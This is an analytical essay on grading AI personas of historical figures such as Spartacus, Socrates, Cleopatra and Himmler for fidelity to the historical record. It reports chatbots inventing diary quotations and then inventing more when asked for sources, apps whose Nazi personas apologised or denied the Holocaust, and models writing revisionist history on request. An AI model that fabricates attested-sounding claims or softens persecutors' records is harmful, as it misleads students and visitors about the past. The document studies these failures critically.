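Lincoln left enough writing that researchers can withhold some of it and test a model against it. Neither Socrates nor Spartacus, the gladiator who led a slave revolt against Rome from 73 to 71 BC, left any writing, but developers have still made personas of both. With so little evidence, a grader needs more than the labels "supported" and "unsupported", because historians also go beyond their sources, in ways that are sometimes legitimate.

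### Four grades of claim

In *The Idea of History*, the philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood notes that ancient writers put Julius Caesar in Rome on one day and in Gaul on a later one, and that historians fill in a journey between the two "with a perfectly good conscience". They have to suppose that he made the journey, just as someone who sees a ship in two places five minutes apart has to suppose that it sailed through the water between them. But a writer who invents the names of the people Caesar met on the road, or what he told them, is writing a historical novel.

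A grader can sort any claim a persona makes into one of four grades:

- **Attested:** a source that stands up to criticism states it. Caesar hurried from Rome to Geneva in 58 BC, by his own account.
- **Inferred:** no source states it, but the evidence would be very hard to explain if it were false. Caesar slept somewhere on the way.
- **Conjectured:** the evidence allows it, but allows other possibilities too. Caesar spent the journey planning how to stop the Helvetii.
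- **Contradicted:** better evidence counts against it. The journey took a month, although Plutarch has him reach the Rhône on the eighth day.

A fabrication is a conjecture, or a claim that contradicts the evidence, presented as attested. A historian can mark a conjecture by writing "perhaps Caesar was planning his campaign". When a Caesar persona says "I thought of nothing but the Helvetii", the first person implies a memory, so any conjecture the persona doesn't mark is a fabrication. An unmarked inference is a smaller fault because the evidence supports the claim.

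Inference can also turn into conjecture gradually. If an argument has three steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%.

Plausibility is not enough to justify a conjecture. The philosopher F. H. Bradley proposed that historians judge reports by whether similar things happen in their own experience. Collingwood objected that this tests only whether something could have happened, so a good historical novel would pass.

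### When silence is evidence

If an event took place, let *r* be the probability that someone recorded it, and *s* the probability that the record survived for historians to find. The probability of finding no record is then 1 − *rs*. If the event never took place, finding no record is almost certain, so by Bayes' rule, finding none multiplies the odds that the event took place by about 1 − *rs*.

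Suppose a Lincoln persona recalls a long speech in the House of Representatives in 1848 that doesn't appear in the *Congressional Globe*. The *Globe* reported House debates, and complete sets survive, so the chance that such a speech would be recorded (*r*) and the chance that the record would survive (*s*) might both be 0.95. Its absence then multiplies the odds that the speech happened by 1 − *rs*, or about 0.10, which lowers even odds to a probability of 9%. For a remark over dinner at Lincoln's Washington boarding house, *r* might be 0.02 and *s* 0.5. The multiplier is then 0.99, so a historian can infer almost nothing from the lack of a record.

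Historians can misjudge *r*. In *Did Marco Polo Go to China?* (1995), Frances Wood doubted that Polo went to China, partly because his book doesn't mention the Great Wall. But most of the wall that tourists see today dates from the Ming dynasty, which began after his death, so there was much less of it for him to see.

Further obstacles can keep a fact from reaching a language model. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026), a criticism of the period-only model Talkie, points out that much never reached print, that much of what was printed has no digital copy, and that most digitised manuscripts have no transcription. If a fact had a 70% chance of passing each of four stages (recording, survival, digitisation and transcription), it would have only a 24% chance of passing all four.

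Models also leave out well-documented material. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four omitted Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental research covers extensively, and mentioned them only when challenged. A newer model made the same omission in March 2026. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports a similar finding by the historian Burzlaff. ChatGPT's account of a child survivor's testimony left out how her mother cut her own finger to give a dying child drops of blood. A persona's failure to mention something is therefore very poor evidence that the record doesn't mention it.

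Heppler (2025) argues in *Generative AI and the Work of History* that models cannot "sit with the silences" as historians do when they ask who is missing from a source and why. This claim is probably too strong, since Heppler concedes that a model might give a reasonable answer if asked why a network of elite correspondents included no women. Waddington's test suggests that it is harder to get a model to identify the absence without a prompt.

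### How far historians go

In an American Historical Association discussion of AI in teaching, one speaker said that historians differ from film scholars because "we know when we started imagining things". Historians have long disagreed about how much imagining to allow.

The Athenian general Thucydides included many speeches in his history of the war between Athens and Sparta, though neither he nor his informants could remember the exact words. He explains in the *History* that he made speakers say "what was in my opinion demanded of them by the various occasions", while staying as close as he could to the general sense of what they said. These aims can conflict, because a speaker may have failed to say what the occasion demanded. Lehmann (2015), in *Thucydides 1.22*, sets out three translations of the passage. In two of them Thucydides preserves the "general sense" of a speech, but in the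 third he preserves its "whole reasoning", which would leave him less to invent.

Thucydides held his account of events to a stricter standard than his speeches. He didn't trust the first informant he met, or even his own impressions, and he compared eyewitnesses who disagreed because of poor memory or bias. Because he explained his methods, readers know that the speeches are partly his own work, though not which sentences are his. A persona's answer resembles one of these speeches, but often there are no original words whose sense it could preserve, as when a model playing Roosevelt answers Trump's question about the canal.

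Natalie Zemon Davis took a bigger risk in writing about Bertrande de Rols, a sixteenth-century French peasant. According to the London Review of Books review of Davis's book, Bertrande's husband, Martin Guerre, disappeared about ten years after they married. Eight years later a man arrived in the village claiming to be Martin, and Bertrande accepted him. He was an impostor, Arnaud du Tilh, and the court in Toulouse condemned him after the real Martin came home in 1560.

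Davis argued in *The Return of Martin Guerre* (1983) that Bertrande knew Arnaud was not her husband. The reference article *Martin Guerre* lists her main reasons: a wife would hardly mistake a stranger for her husband, Bertrande supported Arnaud until the trial and partly during it, and the two told matching stories about their intimate life that they had probably prepared. Finlay replied in *The Refashioning of Martin Guerre* (1988) that Arnaud had deceived her, as the judges believed, and that Davis had projected a modern, independent woman onto the sources. He added that an accomplice would have been foolish to accuse Arnaud of fraud, because she risked being charged with adultery or false accusation herself.

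In *On the Lame* (1988), her reply in the same journal issue, Davis wished that Finlay had paid more attention to her text and to the book about the case by Jean de Coras, one of the judges. She thought he had fallen short of his own standard, "the sovereignty of sources". Finlay's point about the fraud charge is good but not decisive, because Bertrande's family had pressed her to sue. Whether Bertrande knew the man was an impostor remains conjecture. Davis told readers that her book was partly invention, "held tightly in check by the voices of the past", and often wrote "perhaps" or "may have". A Bertrande persona fabricates if it says either "I knew at once he was a stranger" or "he fooled me completely".

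Saidiya Hartman faced an even thinner record in *Venus in Two Acts* (2008). Two African girls died on the slave ship *Recovery*, and a London court tried its captain, John Kimber, for murder in 1792 and acquitted him. The trial records barely mention one of the girls, called Venus. Hartman had wanted to write a scene in which the girls comforted each other, but decided against it. Her method, critical fabulation, rearranges the events in the archive and imagines what might have happened or what someone might have said, to expose how little the record-keepers cared about the girls. It also requires "narrative restraint, the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". The essay therefore doesn't support having a chatbot answer questions as Venus.

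### Spartacus in 3,600 words

The fullest surviving accounts of Spartacus are in Plutarch's *Life of Crassus*, Appian's *Civil Wars* and Florus's short history of Rome. In English translation they are roughly 1,900, 1,300 and 400 words long, about 3,600 in total. Shao and colleagues trained their Spartacus model on 646,000 words of generated "experience", about 180 words for every word in these accounts. Including the fragments of Sallust, the summaries of Livy and other brief mentions might double the ancient total, lowering the ratio to about 90 to one.

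Most of the 3,600 words describe battles. Plutarch and Appian wrote roughly two centuries after the revolt, and no account by a rebel survives. Plutarch says that 78 gladiators escaped, Appian about 70 and Florus about 30. According to Appian, Spartacus was a Thracian who had served with Roman troops, and he divided plunder equally. Plutarch writes that he had a wife with the gift of prophecy, and that he killed his horse before the last battle, saying that he would have plenty of horses if he won and need none if he lost. This is one of the very few remarks that any ancient author attributes to him.

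Shao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for scenes "highly likely to have occurred", and argued that basing them on a profile reduces hallucination. Scenes written this way should contradict the profile less often, but their dialogue is still conjecture. The Spartacus scenes average about 12 turns. Even if each turn independently had a 50% chance of matching the gist of something people really said, only one 12-turn scene in 4,096 would match throughout. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola recommend their method only for figures with "substantial textual records", which rules out Spartacus.

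### Which Socrates?

By contrast, plenty of text about Socrates survives, but the portraits of him conflict. Aristophanes' comedy *Clouds* (423 BC) shows him running a school that studies the heavens and teaches students to win with bad arguments. In Plato's account of his trial in 399 BC, Socrates denies doing either. Xenophon, who was away in Asia during the trial, portrays a more conventional man who gives practical advice.

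Suppose a student asks a Socrates persona what penalty he proposed after the jury found him guilty. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates first suggests meals at public expense and then offers a fine. In Xenophon's *Apology*, he refuses to propose any penalty because doing so would admit guilt. An answer that blends the two matches neither source. Aristophanes wrote *Clouds* 24 years before the trial, so it has no evidence on this question, but it is the only one of the three portraits written during Socrates' middle age, when Plato and Xenophon were small children.

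The developer should therefore name the source in the persona's title, such as "Socrates as Plato presents him in the *Apology*". A grader can then check every answer against one text. For claims about the man himself, the safest evidence is what all three writers report, such as his habit of going barefoot, but that includes very little of his philosophy. Shao and colleagues trained their Socrates on 896,000 generated words, probably more than Plato's surviving works contain.

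### Grading ten claims

Suppose a visitor asks a Spartacus persona who he was and what his revolt was about. This invented answer makes ten claims, none of them marked as uncertain.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| I was born a Thracian. | Attested |
| I served as a soldier with the Romans. | Attested |
| My mother wept when I left. | Conjectured |
| I became a gladiator at Capua. | Attested |
| I knew enough Latin to follow orders. | Inferred |
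| We broke out with kitchen knives and spits. | Attested |
| That night I swore to end slavery in Italy. | Conjectured |
| We climbed down Vesuvius on wild vines. | Attested |
| I divided the plunder equally. | Attested |
| Crixus fought beside me in the last battle. | Contradicted |

Appian writes that Crixus, another leader of the revolt, died in an earlier battle. The persona's oath is possible, but no ancient author mentions it, and Plutarch writes that Spartacus planned to lead his men over the Alps so they could go home.

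The fabrication rate is the share of claims that are conjectured or contradicted but presented as attested. Here it is 3 of the 10 claims, or 30%. If the persona had marked the two conjectures as guesses, the rate would fall to 10%, although the record would still support only seven of the claims.

To calculate coverage, suppose the grader's list consists of the seven supported claims above and five points that the persona missed. The missing points are that someone betrayed the escape plan, that the gladiators seized a wagonload of weapons, that they chose three leaders, that Spartacus wanted to cross the Alps, and that his men refused to leave Italy. The coverage rate is 7/12, or 58%.

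The harmonic mean of the supported share *P* and the coverage *C*, 2*PC*/(*P* + *C*), gives a low score to a persona that says only "I was a Thracian", because its coverage is low.

| Answer | Supported share | Fabrication rate | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten claims | 70% | 30% | 58% | 0.64 |
| "I was a Thracian." | 100% | 0% | 8% | 0.15 |
| The seven supported claims, plus the Alps | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0.80 |

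The scores depend on how the grader divides the answer into claims. Splitting each of the six attested claims into two would lower the fabrication rate from 30% (3/10) to 19% (3/16) without changing a word of the answer. Graders should therefore publish their lists of claims.

Software already does much of this for ordinary factual answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a generated biography into short facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has a model check each fact with web searches. It then combines the supported share with a recall score, which is the number of supported facts divided by a target *K*. With *K* = 12, the ten-claim answer would get the same 0.64.

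These methods need three changes to work for historical personas. The target *K* counts any supported facts, so a Spartacus persona could reach it by listing battles, without saying what he wanted. A web search may return a popular error, such as Spartacus's crucifixion in Stanley Kubrick's 1960 film, when Plutarch and Appian say he died fighting. A single label for all unsupported claims doesn't distinguish an honest guess from a claim that the evidence contradicts.

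### An invented blacksmith and a real diarist

Some researchers want their models to invent. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026), in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, had models play two fictional people in a hillfort in north-western Iberia in the first century BC. Artai, a young warrior, comes to collect a repaired sword from the blacksmith Enko. In one version he owes ten coins but has only three, because he spent the rest on dice and mead. The researchers rated the details the models added from 1, for decoration, to 3, for a detail that a character used as leverage. They also recorded whether the other character accepted it.

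In one dialogue, Artai claimed to have driven off four outlaws from the Atuatuci tribe who were looking for the Silures' iron. The prompt had suggested a lie about outlaws, but the model supplied the tribes. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado earlier called such details "coherent hallucination" and now call them "anachronism-free diegetic amplification" ("diegetic" means belonging to the story). They state that naming a tribe that Caesar documented does not turn the model's sentence into evidence.

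The label is accurate, but it covers only the date. The Atuatuci lived in what is now Belgium and the Silures in south Wales, so the outlaws were far from home. The two researchers classified the inventions themselves and recommend that panels of archaeologists and historians check such details in future. Artai and Enko never existed, so at least no false words are attributed to a real person.

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes what can happen to a real person with almost no presence online. Sand, a historian of Japan, teaches an extract from the wartime diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old schoolgirl whose family printed the diary privately in 2019. In the Japanese countryside in August 1944, she read a newspaper report about civilians who had killed themselves during the Battle of Saipan, and resolved to be no weaker than the women who had died there.

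Sand asked three chatbots what she had written about Saipan. Gemini portrayed her as a typist on the island who lost faith in the war, and gave her diary the opening line "Now begins our cave life", which comes from a Japanese soldier's diary that popular websites often quote. ChatGPT invented direct quotations. When Sand asked for sources, both added to their stories. DeepSeek answered correctly that it knew of no public records of the diary.

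One question to three systems can't show how often this happens, and Sand doesn't generalise from it. But it illustrates what Sand calls the "lowest common denominator problem", in which a model fills a gap with whatever is most common in its sources. Gemini replaced a patriotic schoolgirl with a more familiar figure, a disillusioned civilian trapped in the battle. Because the diary isn't online, ChatGPT's quotations could become easier to find than what the girl wrote if someone posted them.

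Models also fabricate when the source is famous. When Waddington gave Gemini a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* to analyse, it attributed the text to the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and supplied a matching historical context.

### Saying "nobody knows" in the first person

A historian can write that nobody knows the name of Spartacus's mother, but a Spartacus persona can't say so in role, because Spartacus presumably knew it. If the persona says "I have forgotten her name", it invents a lapse of memory. The persona can plausibly claim not to know about smartphones, which Spartacus could never have heard of, but not about things he knew that no surviving source records. Designers therefore have to mark such gaps in the evidence outside the first-person speech.

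A screen could show notes beside the speech, such as "Appian" next to the claim about plunder and "no ancient source" next to the oath, without interrupting the performance. The model shouldn't write these notes from memory, since Gemini and ChatGPT invented more when Sand asked them for sources. It is safer for the software to show passages from a fixed collection and mark everything else as unsupported. Even then, visitors may ignore the notes, and anyone who quotes the speech can leave them out.

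Alternatively, the persona can step out of role and say, "No source records what Spartacus felt that night. Historians disagree about his aims." Listeners can't miss this, even when the figure only speaks aloud. The method suits a Lincoln persona, which would need it only occasionally, but a Spartacus persona would have to step out so often that a narrator might as well give the whole answer.

For people with very thin records, it is usually best to limit the questions. A museum could offer perhaps a dozen that the sources can answer, have a historian approve the replies, and send all other questions to a narrator. This gives up the open conversation that makes personas attractive. But the record can be very short. Everything that Plutarch, Appian and Florus wrote about Spartacus's revolt could be read aloud in less than half an hour, and much of it is about the Romans.

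## Biased sources and softened portraits

Nearly all surviving sources on Spartacus come from the side that defeated him. To find a source's tendency, or slant, historians ask who wrote it, for whom, and what the writer stood to gain. Even a diary can be slanted. The Japanese schoolgirl Setsuko S. kept hers as a school assignment, and Sand notes that her words about Saipan must have pleased a patriotic teacher. She may well have meant them, but the entry is better evidence of what a pupil could hand in than of what she felt.

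A persona inherits the bias of its sources. Training that rewards a model for agreeable answers can add a second bias. The two can push in opposite directions, so a portrait can be too harsh in one sentence and too kind in the next.

### Cleopatra in her enemies' words

In 32 BC Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, was preparing to fight Mark Antony for control of the Roman world, but he had Rome declare war on Cleopatra alone. This made a civil war look like a defence against a foreign queen, and after his victory Roman poets portrayed her as a foreign threat. Propertius called her a whore queen, and Horace wrote that she plotted to destroy the Capitol, the hill at the centre of Rome's state religion. The two main narratives were written later, Plutarch's more than a century after her death in 30 BC and the Roman senator Cassius Dio's more than two centuries after it. But Plutarch had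 some information from her side, including an account of her last days by her doctor, Olympus.

A persona built on these works might say, "I made Antony my slave and swore to give judgment on the Capitol." Dio reports both as charges against Cleopatra. In the first person, an enemy's accusation becomes a confession, and a visitor can't tell where it came from.

Other evidence comes from her own government. A silver coin of about 32 BC shows Antony on one side and Cleopatra on the other, with a Latin title that means "queen of kings". Octavian didn't invent her claim to rank above other rulers, though the title doesn't include a claim to Rome. A papyrus of February 33 BC allows a Roman, probably Antony's general Canidius, to export 10,000 sacks of wheat and import 5,000 jars of wine tax-free each year. Someone, perhaps Cleopatra herself, wrote "make it happen" in Greek at the bottom. Plutarch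 says that she later bribed Canidius to argue for keeping her with the army, and the papyrus gives that hostile story some independent support. An inscription of 41 BC records a decree by Cleopatra and her son protecting Alexandrians who farmed outside the city from extra demands by local officials.

Coins and decrees are biased too, since rulers use them to look powerful and just. A Cleopatra persona can draw on them to talk about taxes, grants and titles, but not about whether she loved Antony or what she hoped to do in Rome. A model's training might also lead it to portray her as a misunderstood stateswoman. Such a persona would be unlikely to mention that Antony had her sister Arsinoe killed at her request, as Appian and Josephus report.

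### When an admission carries weight

Historians give extra weight to a statement against its author's interest, because people seldom invent things that hurt their own cause. Suppose a supporter of Octavian would credit Cleopatra with a good deed 20% of the time if she had done it and 2% of the time if she hadn't. His report makes the odds that she did it 10 times higher. If an admirer would report the deed 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, the admirer's report makes the odds only 1.5 times higher.

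The rule works only if the historian knows what the author's interest was. Horace ends his poem on Cleopatra's defeat by admiring her courage in death, but a brave enemy makes the victory more glorious. Langlois and Seignobos warned against mistaking a boast for a confession, and gave the example of the French king Charles IX, who claimed responsibility for the massacre of Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572. An author's interest can also change with the audience. Johann Nelböck shot his former teacher, the philosopher Moritz Schlick, in Vienna in 1936. When he asked Austria's new Nazi rulers for his release two years later, he presented the murder as a service to National Socialism. A political motive would normally count against a prisoner, but Nelböck had reason to think it would help him with the Nazis.

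A persona has nothing to gain or lose by what it admits, so its confessions deserve no extra weight. They still sound like admissions, so an invented one is especially misleading.

### The app whose Nazis were sorry

In January 2023 the software engineer Sidhant Chadda released Historical Figures, an app that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people. Zane Cooper, a researcher who had taught history, said the dead seemed to have "hired the same PR consultants". The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* reported that the persona of Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and directed the murder of Europe's Jews, said his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he regretted the acts "committed in my name". Henry Ford's persona attributed his antisemitic reputation to "a few isolated incidents".

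The Jerusalem Post reported that the app's personas of Himmler and Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, denied any part in the Holocaust. The app evidently produced both apologies and denials for Himmler, and the record contradicts both. In October 1943 Himmler told SS generals at Posen that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, notes that the Goebbels persona also claimed to have tried to prevent violence against Jews. In his diary for 27 March 1942, Goebbels wrote that about 60% of the Jews then facing deportation from occupied Poland would have to be "liquidated".

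Ford's newspaper ran antisemitic articles for 91 issues from 1920, so calling them "isolated incidents" is false. But he signed a public apology in 1927, while he was trying to settle a libel suit, and the Jewish leader Louis Marshall drafted it for him. A Ford persona set in 1928 could mention the apology, though a historian would give it little weight as evidence of remorse.

Training for agreeable answers probably contributed to Himmler's regret, but the app alone can't show this. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, expressed remorse in memoirs that sold widely, and a model could easily give other Nazis his tone. The denials could come from the defences that accused Nazis offered after the war, in which case the slant would come from the sources rather than from training for agreeable answers. Chadda's instructions to the model may also have mattered.

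Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous* noted that the app described itself as educational and suitable for anyone over nine, yet charged users to talk to Hitler. Chadda conceded that confidence and inaccuracy made a "dangerous combination". Companies still sell large collections of historical personas, including to schools, but nobody seems to have published a systematic test of how the personas of persecutors speak today. The closest evidence comes from studies of the underlying models.

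### Models playing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models play wicked characters worse than good ones. They took 800 characters from CoSER's collection of scenes from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. These ran from paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*. Each model received a profile and a scene, with the instruction that it was an expert actor. A model judge then listed every departure from the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

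*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the sum of the ratings, *D*ₘ is the worst single rating and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. A single speech with one fault of severity 3 would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.15 = 3.35.

Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains is about as much as the score drops when one fault becomes one point more severe. Most of the gap lies between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the models already had difficulty with characters who were selfish but not cruel. Letting models reason before answering didn't help.

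Models sometimes failed by making villains too openly hostile rather than too gentle. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a scheming queen tries to seduce her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two shout insults and threats at each other. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, kept the exchange sly, and the judge deducted half as many points. A persona of a manipulative courtier could fail in the same way.

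Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output. They didn't compare any model before and after such training, and their figures fit the explanation only loosely. Negative traits did draw a larger average penalty than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), but the penalty for loyalty in paragons (3.43) was larger than the one for cruelty in villains (3.33). Claude Opus 4.1, one of their examples of a strongly safety-trained model, scored 0.45 points lower on egoists than on flawed characters. That was close to the average drop of 0.43, while Qwen3-Max dropped 0.65. Scheming may be harder to write than kindness. All the characters were fictional, so the study can't show how the same models would play Himmler.

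### Softened events, exaggerated witnesses

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) measures the softening of history directly, though without personas. It uses 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or movement had promoted. Five small and medium-sized models wrote about every event in 11 formats, such as a textbook passage or a museum label. Three model judges then voted on whether each text was closer to the factual account. In a second round, the prompts asked for the revisionist version.

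| Model | Not factual, neutral prompt | Not factual, revisionism requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

On neutral prompts, models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright. GPT-4.1-mini's most common fault was to mention the event but omit or soften the worst of it, which it did in 54.5% of its non-factual answers. Museum labels were among the least factual formats, and fact checks were among the most. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts, but the judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters on 86.2% of a small sample.

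The second column matters more for personas because asking a model to play a persecutor resembles asking for his version of events, and these models nearly always supplied the version the user asked for. Training may therefore soften a portrait by default without preventing a harsher or more dishonest one, and much depends on how the developer words the instructions. The five models did not include any of the strongest of 2026, which may behave differently.

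Simulated witnesses can also be exaggerated. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) had GPT-4o describe 197 events from 2000 to 2025, each from the viewpoint of someone directly affected, such as a survivor of an Afghan mine collapse, and of someone at a distance, such as a government official. They placed each answer on a scale between the language GPT-4o used for the event alone and the language it used for the role alone, and counted answers closer to the role as more exaggerated. Directly affected personas averaged 0.458 and the others 0.384, a medium-sized difference (*d* = 0.47).

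This probably overstates the caricature. The role "Survivor of the Mine Collapse" already names the event, so a model playing it will talk about the collapse even when nobody mentions it, and its answers to the role prompt and the event prompt are bound to be similar. Lamia and colleagues also didn't compare the personas with real survivors, whose language may be just as emotional.

They also counted passive constructions, which can hide who did something, as in the Himmler persona's "committed in my name". They divided the number of passive subjects by the number of active ones. This ratio was only 0.025 higher on average for directly affected personas, but it differed by 0.5 in one pair, where a North Korean officer said that a missile test "was carried out with precision" and a UN diplomat said that it "destabilizes regional security". Offensive language didn't differ significantly between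 the two groups, so a filter for offensive words would miss both this kind of slant and an apologetic Himmler persona.

Visitors to a Vienna exhibition in 2025 played a game in which they travelled back to 1936 to investigate Schlick's murder. One of five language models narrated each game and played the people they met. Glasauer, Jahrmann and Brandstetter (2026), in *Analysing Historical Distortion in Large Language Model Roleplay*, collected 206 game logs and analysed the 79 in which players had made at least five choices. On average, OpenAI's two models narrated the same murder in slightly positive language and the other three in slightly negative language.

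The prompt told the models to stick to historical facts, but only 8 of the 24 real people named in full in the stories could have been in Vienna at the time. The researchers could find no trace of another six. They checked who could have been there in July, although Nelböck shot Schlick on 22 June, but this mistake is unlikely to change the count much. The result is more about invented encounters than bias. It matters here because historians still disagree about whether the murder was political, and a player can't judge that from the accounts of witnesses who weren't in Vienna.

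### Whether a persecutor should speak

A Himmler persona that repents falsifies the record, but a faithful one can do so too, because Himmler lied. In April 1945, with the war lost, he met Norbert Masur of the World Jewish Congress. By Masur's account, Himmler explained the crematoria as a measure against typhus. A persona anchored to that date could faithfully repeat this claim to a museum visitor, and it would be denying the Holocaust. Himmler boasted to his generals but made excuses to Masur, so a persona needs a stated audience as well as a date.

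Yael Eisenstat, then at the Anti-Defamation League, said that pretend conversations with Hitler would "provide fodder for bigots", according to Black Enterprise's *New App Allows You to Chat With ‘Historical Figures’*. Makhortykh's UNESCO report argues that such impersonations make antisemitic and violent ideologies seem normal. It also cites the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's 2019 advice to teachers, which warns that role play can excite some pupils with the "glamour" of the Nazis and distress others because of their family histories. That advice is about pupils who imagine themselves in the Holocaust. A pupil who interviews a persona keeps more distance, but a charismatic Goebbels persona could still have either effect.

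There is also a good case for letting people in the past say what they believed. Setsuko's real words are less comfortable than the disillusionment Gemini invented for her, but more useful, because they show students how wartime newspapers shaped a girl their own age. Sand also tells students that by 1946 she was working as a nanny for an American family in Tokyo, so that they don't take her patriotism as evidence of a fixed national character. Similarly, students who meet only repentant Nazis would learn little about why so many people followed the real ones.

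But users need the context along with the words. In another of Waddington's sessions on the antisemitic children's book *Der Giftpilz*, ChatGPT offered a link to what it called a scholarly resource. The link led to a neo-Nazi edition whose preface honoured the book's publisher as a martyr, and a pupil might not have recognised it as neo-Nazi.

A narrator can present the persecutor's words with their context. If a visitor asks whether Himmler was sorry, the narrator can quote the Posen speech, describe the excuses he made to Masur, and add that he killed himself in May 1945 before any court could try him. This answers the question better than a persona could, because it shows how Himmler's account changed with his audience. It also addresses the objection, made by the historian of technology Ekaterina Babintseva in Popular Science, that the app hides its sources and offers one narrative where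 there are several.

Dimensions in Testimony, a USC Shoah Foundation project that Makhortykh describes, already avoids inventing speech by matching each visitor's question to a reply that a survivor recorded in advance. A museum could likewise match questions to passages from a persecutor's documents, with a curator's note on each document, without generating new sentences in his voice. But it shouldn't give him a face or an actor's voice, since these could bring back the glamour.

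Refusing to portray some figures at all is simpler, and it rules out invented apologies. But someone has to decide which figures to exclude. Himmler is an easy case, while Ford is harder, and so is a president who enslaved people. Visitors to a collection that kept the victims and removed every perpetrator would also learn about crimes without learning who committed them. Refusal works best when only impersonation is refused and the narrator still answers questions about the person.

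For a public service, the best default is to describe persecutors in the third person. First-person speech is easier to defend in a university seminar, where a historian can set each answer beside the documents and students can look for both source bias and softening. Many people who ask about this history have no historian to help them. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 1,000 people per country, in which 18.6% of Americans and 12.7% of Germans said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. Makhortykh still sees promise in responsive avatars of survivors and in chatbots that draw on high-quality information, if developers build them responsibly. Neither requires a model to speak as a perpetrator.

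## Who can judge a simulated person

A grader has to decide whether a Himmler persona is too remorseful, or whether a Lincoln persona has the wrong view of the war power. To measure fidelity, the grader needs the relevant part of the record and enough skill to interpret it. A living person is usually the best authority on their own views. Experts have read much of the record, while ordinary readers often know only the figure's reputation. A model judge has what it learned in training and any documents in its prompt.

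### Dennett and four imitations

Lincoln can't judge the answers of a model playing him, but the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, was still alive when a model was trained to imitate him. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

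When asked to pick Dennett's answer from a set that included a language model's answers, 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time. The researchers had expected 80%, and guessing would give 20%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, at 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

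If a judge either recognises the real answer or guesses blindly, the share they recognise is

*r* = (*c* − *g*) / (1 − *g*),

where *c* is the share they get right and *g* is the share they would get right by guessing. For the experts, *r* is 0.31/0.80, or about 39%. But the model was also less convincing than "experts were wrong half the time" suggests. The experts' wrong choices were divided among four imitations, so the average imitation got about 12% of their votes, against 51% for Dennett.

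The experts had to decide who wrote an answer, not whether it stated Dennett's views, so fooling them doesn't prove fidelity. They could identify the author from first names such as "Dave" and "Jerry", which have nothing to do with the argument. An answer that Dennett would have fully endorsed counted as a failure if experts could tell that he hadn't written it. An expert who had forgotten Dennett's position on a question might choose a well-written answer that got it wrong. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that the model did not reliably give Dennett's views.

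Dennett's own reaction is more informative about content. He thought most of the model's answers were pretty good and a few were nonsense, and said he would endorse a few of the best. If he and the experts had each marked all 40 answers for agreement with his views, the researchers could have measured how well experts substitute for the person being simulated. That would help in deciding how far to trust historians to judge a simulated Lincoln.

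Even the person being simulated is an imperfect judge. Dennett was about 80 at the time of the experiment, so to judge a simulation of himself in 1969, when he published his first book, he would have had to recall what he thought more than 50 years earlier. People may also prefer a flattering portrait of themselves to an accurate one.

### Friends as judges

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge can question both the real person and the imitator. The three chat by text for up to ten minutes about a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The real person and the imitator use aliases, and the judge then decides which of them is the real person.

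The researchers first tried the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other. They then built a persona of the paper's lead author from an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The persona ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. His friends played against it without knowing an AI was involved.

| Playing the real person | Imitating them | Rounds | Judge's choice |
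|---|---|---|---|
| The person | A friend | 30 | The person in 17 |
| The AI persona | A friend of the author | 10 | The AI in 7 |
| The author | The AI persona | 20 | The author in 13 |

None of these results differs reliably from a coin toss. In the last row, the judges were right in 13 of 20 rounds and needed at least 15 to pass the usual test of significance. But 13 out of 20 is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 82%, so the experiment doesn't rule out that friends can tell the persona from the author. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him harder to recognise.

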